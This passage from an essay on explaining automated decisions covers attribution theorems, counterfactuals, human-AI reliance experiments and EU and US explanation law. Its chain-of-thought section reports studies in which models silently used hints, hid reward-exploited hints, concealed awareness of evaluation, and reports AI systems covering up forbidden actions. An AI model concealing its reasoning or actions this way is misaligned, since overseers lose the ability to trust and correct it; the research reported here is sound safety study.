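Later work suggests that part of the problem has no technical solution. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Income and rent, for example, tend to rise together. Because either can stand in for the other, the bank can train two networks that predict equally well, one relying more on income and the other more on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one network and rent first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can meet both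 requirements only by leaving the order of income and rent open, which makes it incomplete. An applicant refused in March could therefore get a different main reason from an April version of the network, even though that version treats her in exactly the same way.

### What an attribution leaves open

Applicants usually want to know what would happen if something in their file changed, and many attributions are a poor guide to that. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the comparison group. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated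 Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the case in question.

A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Suppose a score depends only on income, the applicant's score is 0.40, and the group's average is 0.30. Completeness fixes the attribution for income at 0.10, whether earning slightly more would raise her score or lower it, because the attribution depends only on her score and the group's average.

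The theorem extends this to any number of features. For any two behaviours near the applicant, such as rising and falling, a moderately flexible class of models contains one model of each kind with the same attribution. The proof constructs them by adjusting each model far away from the applicant until the totals match. It follows that any test based only on the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

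Sensitivity is the worst-case chance that the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance that it gives the all-clear when the behaviour is absent. A test with 90% sensitivity can have at most 10% specificity, which is no better than ignoring the model and raising the alarm at random 90% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of who should be eligible for clinical trials, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that a criterion can have a Shapley value of zero and still have a large effect.

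Worst cases may be rare in practice, so the team also ran experiments on eight datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks, took 20 examples, moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, and recorded the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Simple gradients and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as bad as guessing.

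The theorem does not cover linear models, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. The values of 0.25 and 0.35 are still correct answers to the question that the formula defines. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times on altered inputs, which can work better than the more elaborate methods.

### The change that would have helped

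Counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, apply this advice to individual decisions. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in 2017. A search looks for the altered file x′ that is closest to the applicant's file x and gets an acceptable score:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 0.25

Here f is the bank's network and d measures the distance between files. The search might find that a repayment of 790 instead of 900 would have lowered the score to 0.25. Anyone with access to the network can confirm this by running the altered file through it, so the explanation is exactly right about the one case it describes.

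It is also selective. If d treats a smaller loan as a minor change and a longer time in the job as a major one, the bank tells the applicant about the loan. With other settings, it would tell her that eight more months in her job would have been enough. Both statements can be true, and the choice of d affects the stated reason as much as the choice of comparison group affects a Shapley value. The bank also has to exclude useless advice, such as being younger, and a network that penalises young applicants can go on doing so while every letter correctly mentions the repayment. An examiner looking for discrimination should therefore include age in the search, even if the letter leaves it out. The advice also stops being reliable if the bank retrains the network before the applicant comes back.

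### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that they can read directly. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its user cannot tell which. She also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that a program learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin reported that it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

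A general reason to expect such results is that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them may be simple. Having many good models also makes rankings of correlated features unstable, so a bank may have the best chance of finding a readable substitute on the same data where attributions are least trustworthy.

Rudin's claim was about data in which every column has a clear meaning, such as age or number of offences. It is still a reasonable starting point for loans, bail and many medical scores, and the bank probably doesn't need a neural network to use five facts. The accuracy lost by choosing a readable model can also be smaller than it looks. The pneumonia network that rated asthmatics as low-risk beat the readable model on past records partly because it had learned a pattern that would have been dangerous in use.

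The claim does not apply to systems that work with raw pictures, sound or text. A single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. Some image classifiers compare parts of a picture with stored examples and display the matches, which helps, but an opaque network still determines what counts as similar. No readable model can hold a conversation or write software as today's language models do, so developers cannot choose one for these tasks even if they would accept slightly lower accuracy.

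Tran reports that competitive pressure routinely outweighs the case for interpretable models, as when Tesla chose an opaque end-to-end network for driving. Tran also describes a prevailing but contested view that interpretability often reduces efficiency and accuracy. A buyer can test this view in a particular case by having someone train both kinds of model on the same data and comparing their efficiency and accuracy. If the difference is tiny, the seller has little argument for the opaque model. If it is large, the decision depends on how serious the errors are and who bears the consequences.

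### A language model's own account

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before they answer. The chain of thought seems to be the most convenient explanation, since nobody has to compute a separate one. It is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, tested whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint at one answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. When the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains that left out the hint were longer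 than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking argument was not a sign of candour. When a model was rewarded in training for exploiting hints, it learned to use them but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. When a hint had changed their answer, models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Models least often acknowledged hints that pointed to their own earlier answer, doing so in 35.5% of cases.

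These percentages depend heavily on how faithfulness is judged. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for key phrases rated 74.4% of them faithful, the same search backed by a panel of three language models rated 82.6% faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, rated 69.7% faithful. For hints that appealed to a professor's authority, the panel method and Claude were 43 percentage points apart. A chain of thought might note that the professor favours C, then derive C by an argument that would be unconvincing without the hint. The panel method tended to count the mention as enough, whereas Claude had to judge whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer. One model ranked first under the panel method and seventh under Claude. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the panel method and 74.8% under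 Claude, but the prompts, model version and judges all differed from Anthropic's, so the rise from 39% is not evidence of progress.

Many users see only the final answer, which reveals much less than the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 such answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of the words. The search is crude, because words like "source" or "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons and it misses paraphrases, but the gap is far too wide for a few stray words to explain.

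Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report a more favourable result in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model rate chains of thought for legibility, whether a human can follow them, and for coverage, whether they contain all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored high on hard tasks. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a polished rationalisation could be easy to follow and lead to the stated answer, and so pass both tests, while leaving out the hint that determined the answer. But when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing down the steps, those steps are likely to be part of how it got its answer, so reading them is informative. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a complement to tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

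Chains of thought are becoming less reassuring, because newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to the same post, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A lender or official who plans to keep chains of thought as a record of reasons would have to test each new model.

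### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to avoid these problems by studying a network's internal activity directly. For several years, their leading ambition was to analyse every part of a network. According to Jack Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact to produce behaviour.

The largest teams have since moved away from that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's team, reported that the team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, and that it measured progress by experiment. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model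 could tell that it was being tested.

Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that written reasoning may reveal less in future. Another is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was going on inside the model when it acted. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. A regulator who drafts a duty today should not assume that a full explanation will soon be available, though Anthropic's change doesn't prove that one is impossible.

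*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of numbers that records the model's internal state at some point and describes it in words. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The team corroborated the audit findings by other methods.

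This training rewards descriptions from which the other copy can rebuild the numbers, but it does not directly reward true ones. A phrase could help the copy rebuild the numbers even if the copy interprets it differently from a human reader. The descriptions still became more informative during training. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. For now they are most useful for raising suspicions that investigators can check in other ways.

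In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata disputes that full understanding is so distant and argues that researchers have misread the evidence. Many believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run short of space, so that studying a network required first training a second model to untangle it. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent tangle to faulty designs and weak tools. Almost no neuron in the last layer of an old image model had made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the model, 99% to 100% of them did. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B found one main job for about 90% of the neuron responses it examined and left only 2% to 4% unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model.

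Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis is right, examiners could study networks directly, which would make their work much easier. But a list of what each neuron responds to does not by itself explain a decision. An examiner may know that a neuron in a lender's model responds to recent changes of employment without knowing how much it moved a particular applicant's score. To find out, she has to switch the neuron off, run the applicant's file again and compare the results.

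## Whether explanations help the people who use them

A loan officer who receives a score can err by following it when it is wrong or overruling it when it is right. Even an accurate explanation of the score improves her decisions only if it helps her make fewer of these mistakes. Researchers can measure this by giving explanations to some people but not others and counting the mistakes each group makes.

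### Seeing the formula and missing the error

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate the selling prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, a simple sum that added $350,000 for each bathroom. The model used two facts about the flat for some participants and eight for others.

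In the first of four experiments, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model as a black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula did not account for this unusual combination, so its prediction was much too high, and people who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who could not.

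A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. The team suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat itself, and the other two experiments support this. When people made their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the screen flagged a flat as unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

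This is consistent with the case of the asthmatics with pneumonia, because the researchers there were examining the model itself, while the workers were pricing one flat after another. A readable model may be very useful to someone examining it but do little for someone who uses its output all day.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

By 2020 many studies had reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people. In one study of deceptive reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. In a task like this, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI raises accuracy, and using the AI alone would raise it further.

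Bansal and colleagues chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer, and for logic questions it gave a short argument.

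On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, people with the confidence score 89%, and people with the score and an explanation of the AI's answer 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This pattern did not appear on the book reviews, possibly because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

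The researchers wrote some of the explanations by hand, so flaws in automatic methods such as LIME cannot fully account for the result. An argument for an answer tends to make it more convincing, whether or not the answer is correct. The team also tried showing the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

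### Where researchers have found a benefit

Pooled results from many experiments were at first discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes an earlier analysis, of 44 studies, that also found no significant gain from adding explanations to the AI's output.

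In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team has since reported a more favourable result for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the results, and the most recent run covers 420 papers. People working with generative AI did better than people alone, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But the comparison between experiments with and without explanations is exploratory. The two groups may differ in other ways, and the team did not correct for the number of factors it tested.

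The gain over people alone was also larger when the AI was better at the task than they were, so the problem that Bansal and colleagues identified applies here too. Explanations might have helped people to catch errors, or simply persuaded them to follow a better AI more often. In the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The same doubt about why explanations helped applies to *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which reanalyses an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews. It finds that all three kinds of explanation improved people's accuracy, but AI has usually been much better than people at this task.

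Experiments with experts doing their own jobs give stronger evidence of a benefit. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments with factory workers who inspected electronic products for defects and radiologists who looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a heatmap marking the part of the image that led to it. The heatmaps improved performance by about 8 percentage points for the factory workers and about 5 for the radiologists.

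Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the study with Bansal, proposed in 2023 that explanations help mainly when they let people verify the AI's answer. A radiologist can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a lesion. Highlighted words in a beer review help much less, because the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the praise at the start is taken back at the end. This account fits most of the results above, though it was partly designed to explain them.

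The form of an explanation can also affect how often people follow an AI's advice. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which the AI was sometimes confident and wrong. People followed its advice more often when it came with similar examples than when it came with rules or the features the AI had used. A buyer therefore cannot assume that an explanation that helped in one task will help in another.

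### Civilians, cadets and aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn blame two accidents in 2003, which killed three people, partly on automation bias. The Patriot air-defence system made errors in identifying and tracking aircraft, and its crews were used to relying on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a case of the opposite mistake. In 1988, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

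Horowitz and Kahn studied such mistakes in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They then received advice, which could be wrong, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and in most rounds they could change their answer. They were told whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing, but were given no reasons for the advice.

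People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance by less than two percentage points.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed the AI's advice to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians when counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

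The cadets also seem to have used the information about testing as intended. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Cadets and civilians both failed to follow correct advice about 45% of the time, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a sign of distrust. That figure is probably too high because it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The number of rounds behind it roughly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The study also doesn't prove that military training made the cadets more careful, because they were much better at the task during practice, 59% of them were studying science or engineering, and they took the survey three years after the civilians.

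### What DARPA's programme delivered

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US armed forces, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. DARPA had two kinds of user in mind: intelligence analysts, who have to decide which of their software's reports of suspicious activity to pursue, and operators of autonomous vehicles, who have to decide when to rely on the vehicle. It wanted explanations to help them understand such systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. It required the research teams to test their explanations on users.

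David Gunning, who had managed the programme, reviewed the results with colleagues in 2021. Users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Some teams found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong, the reverse of what Bansal and colleagues found with beer reviews. The programme also showed that no single kind of explanation suits every user. It produced a public collection of software, data and papers, but no standard explanation tool that soldiers could take into combat.

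### Handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers should relate to opaque AI as handlers relate to dogs. A dog handler cannot follow what goes on in a dog's head, but often senses when it is about to misbehave. An AI system's handler would be present while developers train it, and would learn what mistakes it makes and try to trick it. She would go with it on operations, refuse to use it where she expected it to fail, and help the technicians find out what went wrong afterwards. Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency, as it does between people, and that in combat a well-trained gut feeling is quicker than reading an explanation.

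Wood and Rebera add that a commander has a limited capacity for judgement, which fatigue and overload deplete. They recommend that she not deploy an opaque system unless she would otherwise have too little judgement left for the decisions ahead, and no simpler system or colleague can take over some of the work. She might then let the system intercept incoming missiles and drones while making every other decision herself. This advice has a weakness, because she has to assess her own tiredness while she is tired. Wood and Rebera rely on her good character for this, and want superiors to withhold opaque systems from commanders who lack it.

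The campaign group Article 36 holds that control depends on understanding, and this view leads to a serious objection to the handler proposal. A handler may learn from experience that the software is usually right in open country by daylight, but not why it has picked out this particular man. If she can point to nothing about him that makes him a target, she is relying on the software's record and has not judged the target herself.

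Wood and Rebera could reply that the most important reasons are often ones that played no part in the software's output. The software may correctly identify an enemy soldier who is bathing in a river, and a human may still hold fire because he is bathing, a reason that no explanation of the output would have mentioned. The operator may also have other evidence, such as live video of a man carrying a rocket launcher, and then she does not need the explanation.

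This reply works for targets that a person can observe, but not when software picks someone out because of patterns in thousands of phone records, which nobody could go through by hand. Without an explanation, even an experienced operator cannot get from the software's output to facts about that person, and so has no basis for judging them.

A handler's intuition may also be unreliable. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who held very different views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it becomes reliable only in a fairly regular environment and with enough feedback to learn from. A handler gets both during training, but in combat the enemy changes tactics, and often nobody confirms whether the person killed was a fighter. Some of what she knows about how the system behaves also goes out of date whenever developers retrain it. Wood acknowledges that a software fault, unlike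 a dog's mistake, can also affect many weapons at once.

Wood accepts that explanations might either help handlers or give them a false sense of security, and that only research on real teams can show which. Little of that research exists yet. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task, most of them on classification or prediction. The results from West Point are encouraging, but those cadets had never worked with the AI before, so the study did not test the effect of familiarity with one particular system.

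### Sixty proposals an hour

Suppose an operator receives 60 proposed targets an hour and six of them are wrong. She has a minute for each, about as long as the participants in Bansal's study spent on one logic question. To check a proposal properly, she has to compare it with video and other reports, which takes five minutes and reveals any mistake. She can check 12 proposals an hour and has to approve the other 48 unchecked. If she picks the 12 at random, she will catch 1.2 of the six mistakes on average.

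Now suppose every proposal comes with an explanation that takes ten seconds to read. Reading all of them takes ten minutes and leaves time for only ten checks. This is worthwhile if the explanations help her choose what to check so that more than 12% of the proposals she picks are wrong, compared with 10% of all proposals. Explanations that make wrong proposals look sound would instead lead her to check fewer of the wrong ones.

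| How the operator chooses what to check | Checks per hour | Share of checked proposals that are wrong | Mistakes caught | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 | 10% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| With explanations that raise suspicion in the right places | 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| With explanations that make wrong proposals look sound | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| At random, approving only what she has checked | 12 | 10% | 1.2 | 0 |

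A handler who knew from experience which proposals to suspect could do slightly better than the second row, since she would have no explanations to read and could spend the whole hour checking. A warning that a case is unusual might achieve much the same, as it did with the flats. Either way, about half the mistakes would still get through. Only the procedure in the last row prevents them all, but it cuts approved targets from 60 an hour to about 11, which an army that bought the software for its speed will not like.

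The time real operators have for each target is disputed. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of seconds per target for one Israeli system were probably wrong. More time would not fully solve the problem, because attention also fades when a system is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

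### Laws that rely on a human check

Many laws allow officials to use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, while others require that officials be able to override the algorithm or understand how it works. Green argues that the evidence shows people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm by making it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm and to blame the official overseeing it when it fails.

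He proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead.

Green's claim about what people can do is a little too sweeping. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in their 2024 review, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. A human check can work well when the person is good at the task. This strengthens the case for Green's remedy, because an agency cannot know whether a human check will help until it has tested its own staff.

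Such a test can be simple. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring both how well people recover from the AI's errors and how confident they feel. An army could mix proposals it knows are false into an exercise, send them at the rate it plans to use in war, and count how many its operators approve.

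## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found that she was not creditworthy enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes her attempts to find out why.

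CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Companies may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

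Article 15 lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them. If the company makes decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences the company expects for them.

### A disputed right

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would create a right to explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not:

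1. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own.
2. The legislators considered putting a right to explanation into the binding text and left it out.
3. Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, under which a company has to inform people when it obtains their data, usually before it has decided anything about them.
4. So "the logic involved" means how the system works in general, and the company need not give reasons for a particular decision.

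Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, especially to contest the decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be neatly separated from explaining the decision, since a person who knows how the system works and what data it used can work out her own result. This is clearly true of the bank's five-line rule, but not of its neural network.

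The Court of Justice settled the main question in CK's case, holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result, because they cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court, had taken the same view. Wachter et al. were right that a recital creates no duty by itself, but the Court used recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which does create one.

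### Whose decision it is

The right applies only to automated decisions, and a bank and a credit agency can each deny having made one. In Blasek's (2025) sketch of how this worked in Germany, the bank refused a loan because of a score it could not explain, and the agency that had calculated the score replied that it had not decided anything.

In 2018, after a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and she sued.

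In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the duty to explain would fall on the lender alone, although only the agency could explain the score. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 itself. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, and Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ban applies even if nobody invokes it.

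The judgment makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each score. A loan officer who nearly always follows the score adds little to the decision. But a lender may also look at payslips and existing debts, and the Court gave no test for how much weight the score must carry. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Court left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal of OQ's loan and, if so, whether an exception applied.

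The administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled on 19 December 2025, more than seven years after OQ's first request. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the court found SCHUFA's answer too general. SCHUFA must explain individually which procedure and principles it applied to OQ's data. The regulator must take action against SCHUFA to obtain this, but it can choose how.

### What the company has to explain

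CK's case was also slow. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment, and the company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had reached her score. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

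CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores from the same calculation rule for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer

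The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK information, including a score, that suggested her credit standing was very good. But the phone operator had refused her on the basis of an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

The Court of Justice took a different approach from the expert and held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The company must make clear which of her data it used and how, even if its system is complex. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

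This suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation. For example, the bank could write to its applicant that a smaller repayment would have brought her score within the limit. That letter could be true without mentioning that her age counted against her. National courts will have to decide whether it describes the principles the bank "actually applied" or only one change that would have led to a different result.

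The same phrase creates a problem for post-hoc explanations that only approximate a model. The Court does not exempt a company that cannot find an accurate and intelligible explanation. Such a company would presumably have to choose another system for these decisions, much as Vredenburgh's right to explanation would require when the stakes are high.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled this out because EU law requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case. A company that wants to withhold information from a customer must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see, so CK may never see the formula.

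This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves CK dependent on the official who examines the secret material. She can check her personal data herself, and the Court said she could also obtain the profile that the phone operator had received. To check whether the explanation matches the calculation, she would probably need something like the expert's list, which the judgment does not guarantee her. She cannot rely on an authority that lacks the staff or the will to make that comparison, as in Vienna.

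German case law has moved from protecting the secrecy of scoring methods towards disclosure. Blasek notes that in 2014 the Federal Court of Justice protected SCHUFA's formula, the weights of its factors and its method of forming comparison groups. In April 2025, a regional court hearing another claim about scoring held that people can learn which inputs affected their score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy does not prevent this (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

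### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right does not apply when a human makes a real decision with a machine's help. *Article 86* of the EU AI Act covers these cases too, because it applies to any decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

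The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has to give the explanation. In CK's case that would be the phone operator, which might know only that her score was too low. It could say that the score decided the matter and claim to have described both the system's role and the main element of the decision. This could reopen the gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed if Article 86 replaced other EU rights, but it adds to them, so CK could still send an Article 15 request to the agency.

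It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the EU postponed the main high-risk rules for credit, employment and similar uses until December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, but not Article 86, whose original starting date was 2 August 2026. A company could argue that the right covers no system until the classification rules apply.

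### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a machine decided, so an applicant does not have to prove that the decision was automated.

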